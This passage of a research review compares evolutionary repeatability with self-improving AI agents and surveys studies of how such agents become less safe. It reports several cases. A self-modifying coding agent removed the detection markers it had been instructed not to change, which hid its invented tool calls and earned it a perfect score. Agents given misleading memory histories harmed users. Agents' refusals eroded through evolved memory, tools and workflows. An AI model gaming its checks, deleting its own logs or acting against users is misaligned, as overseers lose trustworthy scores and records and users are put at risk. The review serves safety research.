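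The final value of a trait in copy j of ancestor i is x = m + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ, where m is the overall average, hᵢ is how far the average for that ancestor's descendants differs from m, and cᵢⱼ is how far the copy differs from the average for that ancestor's descendants. Adaptation is the change in m from start to end. The variance of h measures history, and the variance of c measures chance.

For example, suppose three ancestors score 2, 4 and 6, and each founds two populations. If each pair ends at 9 and 11, every ancestor's descendants average 10, up from an overall average of 4, and the remaining differences are all due to chance. If the pairs instead end at 5 and 5, 7 and 7, and 9 and 9, the average has risen by 3, chance has had no effect, and the original differences remain.

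Travisano and colleagues took one genotype from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three populations from each and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. Selection brought the populations to similar fitness whatever their history. It made them converge much less in cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness and depended more on history and chance.

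Later experiments had mixed results. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that a virus's history affected which genes changed but not the resulting traits. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, both the genetic changes and the traits of heat-adapted *E. coli* depended on the starting genotype. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* found that distant ancestry and recent adaptation both affected fitness, but only the effects of recent adaptation followed a predictable pattern.

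In *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) applied the method to digital organisms. They let populations in Avida evolve in one environment, then moved copies of them to another. The copies adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness, especially when the two environments were similar. Populations soon lost the ability to do computations that the new environment did not reward. History also affected which abilities they could evolve, since populations that had evolved few computational abilities in the old environment failed to acquire them in the new one.

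In 1998, Taylor and Hallam studied contingency in artificial evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues describe both studies as preliminary, and note that neither dealt with safety or recent open-ended search algorithms.

### Forking an AI search

Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a fixed time, forking it into independent copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge.

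Suppose researchers run a search for 100 rounds, then restart ten copies from round 100 and ten from round 0. If the copies from round 100 all produce similar agents while those from round 0 produce many different kinds, something in the first 100 rounds largely determined the outcome. If both groups vary equally, those rounds did little to determine it. By restarting copies from many points, researchers could look for the stage at which a particular ability becomes likely, as Blount and colleagues did for citrate use.

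As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for evolution driven by language models. The technical obstacles look modest, because a fork requires a complete saved copy of the search, including its archive and memory, and continued access to the same language model. It doesn't require the ability to repeat a run exactly, which many of these systems lack. *Habitats* (2026), for example, fixes the random seeds for its environments and learning algorithm but not for the language model, which it calls through a commercial service. In *AgentGA* (2026), which evolves the starting points for coding agents, two attempts that begin identically can go in quite different directions because the agent happens to read a different file first.

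What researchers have published are whole runs repeated from the beginning. Most of these report stable scores:

- *ReVEL* (2026) evolves problem-solving rules for tasks such as packing items into bins. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of its final results on bin packing was at most 0.16 percentage points.
- *M$^\star$* (2026) evolves the memory code of agents. In five runs on each of three benchmarks, the standard deviation was at most 10% of the average score, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the best fixed alternative.
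- *EVIL* (2026) evolves forecasting algorithms, and found "moderate variability" over five runs.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evolves what a simulated agent observes and what it is rewarded for. All five runs reached a success rate of at least 97% on an easy task and at least 87% on a medium one. On a hard task, two runs reached 76% and 69%, while the other three never got above 10%. The average on the hard task, about 30%, is far from the result of any single run.

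Two other studies looked at the programs as well as the scores. Gurkan and colleagues, whose experiments without selection showed how narrow a language model's edits can be, also ran 30 chains of edits from a single starting program for each of four prompts. Chains with the same prompt visited very similar numbers of program structures. Many chains settled into short cycles, and one alternated between the same two programs for most of its 300 steps. A few trials are therefore a good guide to later ones with the same prompt and model.

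*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model evolved a new program to beat the earlier ones. The study ran this process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written program, and tested the winners against 317 human-written opponents not used in training. Over successive rounds, the winners from different runs became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but their code remained as varied as before.

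This resembles the bacteria, which reached similar performance through different genes, but the effect was weak. It did not appear in every run, and if the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. With only one run per starting program, the experiment also cannot separate the effects of history from those of chance. The repeated runs of each other system began from copies of a single starting point, so they can show only the effects of chance.

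### Is average performance more repeatable than innovation?

The bacterial fitness curve and the single appearance of citrate use suggest that average performance is repeatable but particular innovations are not. Travisano's results and the Core War programs also fit this pattern, though both parts of the claim need qualifying.

Average performance is repeatable when it comes from many small improvements that can substitute for one another. If one population misses a helpful mutation, it can find another that is nearly as good. But when performance depends on an innovation, it is no more repeatable than that innovation. The hard task in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* seems to be an example. A run had to find a useful way of observing the world and a useful reward at the same time, and runs that did not find both scored close to zero.

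Some changes, however, are highly repeatable. Lenski and colleagues note that the same genes acquired beneficial mutations in most or all of the twelve populations, although the exact DNA changes were rarely identical. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) also finds that closely related populations often evolve through changes in the same genes, and that this happens less often as their lineages diverge. Weinreich's 18 open routes are another example. An innovation is likely to recur if it has few prerequisites and every step towards it is beneficial.

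Repeatability also depends on how finely we describe the result. Better growth recurs more often than a mutation in a particular gene, which in turn recurs more often than an exact mutation. Much of the apparent repeatability of averages comes from describing the outcome coarsely. Such averages don't help predict harm that depends on the details, for instance when two agents have the same score but one of them got it through an unintended solution.

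Rare innovations are also the hardest outcomes to rule out by rerunning a search. Five runs can be enough to estimate an average score, but they are almost useless for excluding a rare event. If a particular harmful behaviour appears in none of the five, its chance per run could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate it would be absent from all five about 5% of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without the behaviour.

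### From bacteria to AI systems

The best evidence that evolution's average path is predictable comes from bacteria that Lenski's group kept in conditions as constant as possible. Evolving AI systems differ from these bacteria in several ways that affect whether their average path should also be predictable.

A language model's edits are directed by its training and by any information it receives about the parent program's failures, whereas mutations in bacteria occur without regard to whether they will help. This can make runs with the same model more alike, since they share its tendencies. But the agreement may then reflect the model more than the problem, and may disappear when developers switch models. Gurkan and colleagues found that models that explored few structures under one prompt generally explored few under others too.

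Language models can also make several changes in one edit. In Weinreich's enzyme, 30 intermediate combinations lie between the original and the version with all five mutations, and selection can only pass through those that are improvements. A language model could make the equivalent of all five changes at once. An AI system may therefore be able to take routes that are closed to evolution by small steps, so the number of routes open to evolution no longer limits where the search can go.

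A self-modifying system can change the process that produces its variants. The three bacterial populations whose mutation rates rose a hundredfold changed in a similar way, though only in the rate of mutation, and they improved faster than the others. A system like the hyperagents, which can rewrite its own method of improvement, could also change the kinds of edits it makes, and a curve fitted to its earlier rounds might no longer fit later ones.

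Billions of mutations arose in each bacterial population, so common beneficial ones were almost certain to appear in all twelve. *M$^\star$* had a budget of only 20 iterations per run. With so few candidates, an early lucky edit can determine the direction of the whole search.

Finally, a deployed AI system's environment shifts as users change what they ask for, competitors respond, and developers replace the tests. Such shifts don't always make outcomes less repeatable. The Core War programs became more alike while facing a changing set of opponents, but those opponents changed by a fixed rule inside a simulator that the researchers controlled. Moving K12 bacteria to fresh medium once a week instead of once a day was enough to produce citrate users within two weeks, without any genetic engineering.

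## What has selection produced that its designers did not intend?

A result can recur in every rerun of evolution and still be one that nobody wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues, who proposed the forking experiment, distinguish three levels at which a designer's intention can get lost:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants.
- The explicit incentive is what the algorithm rewards.
- The agents' own incentives are whatever the resulting agents pursue.

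Suppose a designer wants robots that deliver parcels, and rewards simulated robots for reaching the customer's door. A robot that drops its parcel at the start and runs to the door earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. If every door in the simulator is green, selection may also produce robots that head for green objects. These robots would score perfectly in the simulator but head for the hedges on a street with green hedges. The designer could catch the dropped parcels by examining the scoring rule more carefully, but would have to test the robots in a new environment to discover that they head for anything green.

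### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unintended results. In one of the oldest, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and rewarded them for their speed over the ground. He wanted them to walk or crawl, but some runs produced tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

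GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving changes to it, had to fix a faulty sorting program. GenProg's score measured whether the items in the program's output were in order. It made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

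In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved program won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed. Programs were explicitly rewarded for winning, and the rules did not forbid crashing the other player.

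In all these cases, the designer could have fixed the score after seeing the trick, but Charles Ofria had more trouble with his digital organisms. He wanted to study evolution without mutations that speed up copying, so his system paused each new mutant, tested it in a separate environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off for a while, then rose again. The organisms had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

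Ofria made the inputs in the test resemble the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to randomize whether they performed the computations that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed it could still copy quickly later. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

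Ofria's test favored any variant that copied itself slowly during the test and quickly elsewhere. Mutation eventually produced one, without any organism having to understand that it was being tested. Once Ofria used the test to decide which organisms survived, passing it became weaker evidence of how an organism would behave outside it.

Researchers submitted these individual cases because they were surprising. The cases show that selection has produced unintended results in very simple systems, but they cannot show how often this happens.

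### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Some current systems apply selection to programs that write programs. One of them is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the predecessor of the hyperagents. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. Their machine tries each change on a benchmark instead:

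1. An archive holds every working agent so far. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files.
2. The algorithm draws a parent from the archive at random. It favours agents that solve many tasks and have few working children.
3. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
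4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the strongest agents then attempt a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

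1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children. The second solves 40%, the third solves 20%, and neither has any. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances of being chosen as a parent are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is more likely to be chosen than the first, which scores higher, because the first already has four working children.

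The best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. The evolved agents could replace a single piece of text in a file without overwriting the rest, and could make several attempts at a task and pick the best. An engineer might have made the same sort of improvements, so in this run selection mostly produced what the designers wanted.

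Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see whether they mattered. They tested these versions on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
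| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The comparisons are useful controls, but some of the 11-point difference between the full method and the version with a fixed editor could be chance, because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot. Three runs of the full method on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

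The scores in the table also come from the tasks that guided the search. On Polyglot, the search used only 50 tasks, and the evolved agent gained 24 points on them. On the full benchmark, the same agent gained 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was nearly a third smaller, probably because the search had favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

How much of the rest carries over to another language model varies a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested evolved and starting agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored 36.8% on Polyglot, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the scores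 a current system would reach.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its own agents. The fault was that, in very long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run them.

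To detect this, the agent's code inserted markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations. Those that avoided them completely could score up to 2 by also using tools in every call to the model. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks.

After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 with only two modifications in its ancestry. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer recognise them without the markers.

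This is objective hacking, a high score obtained in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. It is a single case, but an informative one, because someone who trusted the scores would have picked the agent with the broken detector over the one that had partly solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough here because they relied on markers in code that the agent could edit.

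Because Zhang and colleagues kept a complete archive, they could trace the perfect score to one change in the code and read it. They also ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access, confined the changes to the agents' own Python code, and did not use the evolved agents in real software development. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. The isolation would have limited the damage from a harmful change even if they had failed to notice it. Reading the code helps only if the reader understands it, and they warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex to understand.

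### Does a high score predict good descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform.

Wang and colleagues' system judges an agent by the share of tasks that it and its descendants solve together. Suppose agent A solves 40 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 200, while agent B solves 30 of 100 and its descendants solve 90 of 200. A scores higher on its own, but the search favours B because B's lineage solved 40% of its tasks and A's solved 33%. The researchers report that this method found better coding agents than earlier methods did, and used less computing time.

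Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. Someone approving new agents one at a time by their scores might have rejected both. A version of the system that always chose the best agent as parent ended about ten points lower than the full method. These results concern coding skill, so they don't show whether safe behaviour in a parent predicts safe behaviour in its descendants.

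If higher scores don't reliably make an agent better at improving itself, a rising score is not evidence that improvement is speeding up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey posted at the end of September and not yet peer-reviewed, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It also finds that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, though this doesn't rule out acceleration in future systems.

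### Agents that become less safe as they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks measured coding, and an agent can get better at coding while becoming less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked at four things a self-improving agent can change: its language model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task). They measured safety after each change and then tried a simple fix. In the table, higher numbers are safer.

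| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Qwen2.5-7B trained itself on coding problems | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: a coding agent stored strategies from earlier tasks | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools: an agent considered code with hidden malicious parts | Refusals | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: a search optimised an agent's steps for coding | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

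Shao and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which one language model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. They tested it on versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They also tested AgentGen, which generates its own planning tasks, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All the models became less safe, even though the training data contained no explicitly harmful material. When they repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two 7-billion-parameter models and checked them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

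A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks it has recently failed. After this training, it no longer refused the harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

These experiments compare the same model before and after training, so they show that safety fell but not that self-generated tasks caused the decline. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which seemingly harmless fine-tuning also weakened safety, so a model trained for as long on human-written problems might have declined just as much. Extra safety training at the end, intended to reverse the decline, recovered only about three points and left the model less safe than it was before.

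### What agents learn from their own successes

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its model. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on SWE-bench for three rounds and store summaries of strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without the stored strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced the harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, produced the harmful code for 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the rest.

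Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to make an independent decision raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. Nothing else about the agent changed, which is good evidence that the stored strategies caused the difference in refusals, but the comparison tested only one agent on one set of requests.

Another experiment tested seven models with 40 invented histories of past decisions and their ratings, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one history, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people. Given this history, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who said they had been shot. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases, averaged over three runs. Without the histories, none of the seven models did so in any case.

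This shows that capable models will follow a misleading record. But the researchers wrote the records, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary use would produce one. To address this, they simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a service agent and its customers, with a safety test every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then deteriorated suddenly by round 60. The logs showed that between those two tests it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

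The self-training models became less safe gradually, so checks every ten steps would have given some warning. The customer-service agent became less safe suddenly. It passed five tests in a row before the event that changed its behaviour, so those tests gave no warning. The agent result comes from one simulation with ten questions per test, so it shows that sudden change is possible but not how common it is.

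*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the 40 invented histories on 11 newer models. Both studies came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and some people worked on both, so this is not an independent replication. In customer service, ten of the models were unsafe in at least 90% of cases with the histories, compared with 10% or less without them. In sales, however, the same ten were unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases even without the histories.

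Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas, with or without the histories, so models do not inevitably learn bad habits from memory. But with only 40 cases, even if we treat them as a random sample, its true rate of unsafe responses could be as high as about 7%.

The effects of a written warning varied by model and setting. It reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. In sales, it raised two other models' rates of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points, or two cases out of ten. Someone who tested the warning only on GPT-5.2 in sales would have thought it solved the problem. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, and the mixed results are a reason to test the new versions instead of assuming they are better or worse.

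### Tools and workflows

To test how safely agents create and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might unpack a trustworthy archive of files and save a tool for doing so, then have to unpack an archive that may have been tampered with. Across eight models, agents did the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, either because the saved tool had a vulnerability or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

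Liu and colleagues found rates of unsafe cases between 24% and 56% in the 11 newer models. They report a rate of zero before the agents began to create tools, but that rate had to be zero because they counted a case as unsafe only if the agent reused a saved tool. The results therefore don't show whether saving tools made the agents less safe than writing new code for each task would have.

Shao and colleagues also offered agents 371 copies of popular software projects into which they had inserted malicious code. The six models tested refused between 0.3% and 7.3% of them. These agents hadn't evolved over many rounds. The experiment tests whether an agent lets a dangerous tool into its collection, where it could reuse the tool in later tasks.

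In the two models for which Shao and colleagues report results, refusals rose to about 69% when the models were instructed to check for danger first. Among the newer models, a similar reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95% to under 3% but left Seed-OSS-36B's at 89%.

The workflow experiment is the clearest case of selection reducing safety. A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to arrange calls to Qwen2.5-72B, scoring each arrangement on programming problems. The winning arrangement made three independent attempts at each problem and chose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about this arrangement looks dangerous.

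The step that chose among the attempts tended to prefer the most complete answer. That is usually the best answer to an ordinary programming problem, but when the request was for malicious software, it meant choosing working code over a harmless imitation. Asking this step to consider safety reduced harmful results only to 77.5%. The finding comes from one evolved workflow, but the explanation suggests that any selection for completeness could have a similar effect when an agent ought to refuse a request.

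### How a one-off failure becomes inherited

Most failures of software agents disappear when the conversation ends. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again. A model later trained on its work may learn the same shortcut. Both agents make the same original mistake, but selection and inheritance act on it only in the second.

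Gong and colleagues distinguish six forms that this can take:

- Intent drift: successive updates shift an agent's priorities, for example from replicating results carefully to getting publishable ones.
- Error accumulation: later changes build on an earlier mistake, as when an inaccurate summary becomes the basis for several skills.
- Experience contamination: false, biased or malicious information gets into the material that an agent keeps.
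- Safety-property erosion: an update that improves performance weakens a restriction that used to hold.
- Selection distortion: an evaluator with a blind spot repeatedly accepts unsafe changes, or the evaluator itself changes.
- Inheritance and propagation: an unsafe tendency passes to descendants or to other agents.

One incident can take several of these forms. AFlow's workflow involved both selection distortion and the erosion of refusals. The service agent's refund contaminated the agent's experience and then shifted its priorities.

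Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that inherited information can be legitimate when an agent stores it but become unsafe when the agent reuses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than it originally had. For example, a user may tell an agent to delete one folder without asking for confirmation. If the agent saves this as a general rule, it may later delete other people's files without asking. An evaluator that measures speed would favour the rule because it saves time. However, Chen and colleagues point out that evidence of a change's usefulness is not permission to apply it elsewhere.

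A flawed change can also affect later changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent that judges its own skills badly may save one that passes its tests but fails in real use. That skill then influences the next ones the agent writes. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that self-evolution lets attacks that would have ended with one session persist through a lineage.

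Deleting the original mistake may therefore not be enough, because it may already have affected other skills, summaries or a model's weights. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through generated training data that did not visibly express it, so someone reading the data would not have known what to delete.

Chen and colleagues note that one successful example is enough to show that an attack works, but showing that a repair works requires checking everywhere the bad influence might reappear. They reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs reach the descendants of a bad change or last once the agent starts adapting again.

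Researchers can also easily mistake a shared cause for inheritance. If ten descendants of one agent all write insecure code, they may have inherited a flawed skill, or they may all use a language model that tends to write insecure code. Gong and colleagues recommend tracing where each change came from and testing descendants independently. For example, researchers could remove the suspected skill from some of the ten and see whether their code becomes more secure.

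### A self-modified agent that became safer

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can execute commands, manage files and use a web browser. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that such agents keep their identity and memory in ordinary text files. These files steer what the agent's language model does without giving the agent new abilities, so an agent that edits them changes its own later behaviour.

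Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recorded how they rewrote the file that holds their core instructions. The agents used four language models and began with instructions to be trusting, moderately careful or very careful. Agents with weaker models read posts without changing their instructions, while those using MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote theirs a good deal. Agents told to be very careful tended to leave their instructions unchanged.

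Liu and colleagues then gave agents using each of the four models the file that one moderately careful MiniMax agent had rewritten. They tested each one before and after on 30 web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents.

| Model | Hijacked with original file | Hijacked with rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
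| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

None of the four models became easier to hijack, and two improved by three or more cases. The other two improved by one case each, which could easily be chance. All four results depend on the same rewritten file, so they are not four separate examples of self-modification making an agent safer. They show that a change made by one agent can benefit agents that inherit it, even if those agents use different models.

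Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the posts the agents had read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 were about safety awareness. The researchers would expect far fewer on an ordinary forum, and they suspect that people had influenced the content. If they are right, the same agent might have become easier to hijack after 48 hours of reading posts that praised trusting strangers.

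## Which traits does selection favour over many generations?

A change such as the rewritten instruction file becomes common only if agents that carry it leave more descendants than agents without it. The Price equation gives the exact change in a trait's frequency over one generation. Predicting the change over hundreds of generations is much harder, especially when the programs under selection also design their own successors.

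### The Price equation

Suppose three variants of an AI agent each make up a third of a population. In every generation, each agent of the first variant leaves one descendant, each of the second leaves two, and each of the third leaves three. Average fitness is 2. After one generation the variants make up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the population, so average fitness rises to (1/6 × 1) + (1/3 × 2) + (1/2 × 3) = 2.33.

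Now suppose that only the third variant deletes its own logs. The share of agents that delete their logs has then risen from one third to one half, whether or not anyone wanted that. Deleting logs need not have helped these agents multiply, since people may have copied them because they were cheap to run.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the general formula. Write xₙ for the share of variant n, fₙ for its fitness and F for the average fitness. Selection changes the variant's share to sₙ = xₙfₙ/F. Write zₙ for the value of some trait in variant n (here 1 if it deletes logs and 0 if not), and z′ₙ for the average value among its offspring. Then:

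change in the average of z = Cov(f/F, z) + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The first term is the covariance of f/F and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when fitter variants have more of the trait. In the example it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which equals the rise in log deletion. The second term measures how offspring differ from their parents. It is zero in the example because every copy is exact.

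Inexact copying can cancel the effect of selection. If one in three offspring of the third variant stopped deleting logs, one third of the population would still have the habit. If more than one in three stopped, the habit would become rarer, even though the fittest agents had it.

The trait can also be fitness itself. With exact copying, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, here (2/3)/2 = 1/3. Variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. This result is a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example, the third variant reaches 64% of the population after two generations, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

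Mutation can change which variant selection favours. Suppose one variant leaves three offspring but only 40% of them still work after mutation, while another leaves two and 90% of them still work. The first multiplies by 1.2 per generation and the second by 1.8, so the less fertile variant takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

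The Price equation is always correct, but using it to forecast a trait requires knowing each variant's fitness and what its offspring will be like. When an AI writes its own successor, nobody knows what that successor will be like.

### Programs that design their successors

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with an infinite tree of possible programs. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, and none lead back to an earlier program. The infinite tree is an idealisation, but the number of programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

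In this model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants, but people do not choose the descendants' designs. If a program has a fitness of 3 and designs successor A two thirds of the time and successor B one third of the time, the next generation contains two units of A and one of B for every unit of the parent.

Average fitness need not rise under these rules. If each program designs only one possible successor, and that successor is always slightly less fit than its parent, fitness falls in every generation. Selection cannot stop the decline because there are no alternative successors. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to keep designing worse successors, but a temporary fall could be a necessary step towards something better. For example, two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored below their own parents.

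In the long run, selection depends on how fast a program's whole lineage grows. Let Z(s) be the amount of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. Harris defines the program's lineage exponent as the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases, if that limit exists. This is the geometric mean of the lineage's growth factors per generation, taken over the long run.

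For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The population starts with one unit of each:

| Generation | Descendants of A | Descendants of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 512 | 99% |

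A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's lineage takes over despite its slow start. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, is designed to detect this kind of potential. But a lineage exponent depends on every future generation, so no finite record can determine it. For example, B's descendants could all be useless from generation 11 onwards.

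A program's exponent is at least as high as any of its descendants' exponents, because their descendants are also its own. Over time, selection therefore eliminates lineages without adding potential that the first program lacked. If all the exponents exist, only lineages with the same exponent as the first program can keep a share of the population.

### Locked copies

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, f*, if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies of itself.

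Suppose that f* is 10 and η is 10%. Compare the locked programs with fitness above 9.5 to everything else:

- The locked programs above 9.5 multiply by more than 9.5 in each generation, and all their offspring stay in the group.
- Locked programs at or below 9.5 multiply by at most 9.5.
- An unlocked program above 9.5 multiplies by at most 10, but at least a tenth of its offspring join the first group. The rest grow by a factor of at most 9.
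- An unlocked program at or below 9.5 multiplies by at most 9.5.

The first group therefore grows faster than the others and eventually makes up almost the whole population. The same argument works for 9.9, 9.99 and any other threshold below 10, so average fitness approaches 10.

Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only a long-run average growth factor of 1 (a tenth of 10), and average fitness may rise and fall for ever. Locking also achieves less if fitness has no upper limit. Programs with zero fitness can then repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population, because a few extremely fit programs keep producing them.

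The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. For example, a locked lineage with a fitness of 10 that starts at a millionth the size of another locked lineage with a fitness of 9.5 takes about 270 generations to catch up. The theorem also requires fitness to stay fixed, but a chatbot with frozen code may still lose resources when its users' needs change.

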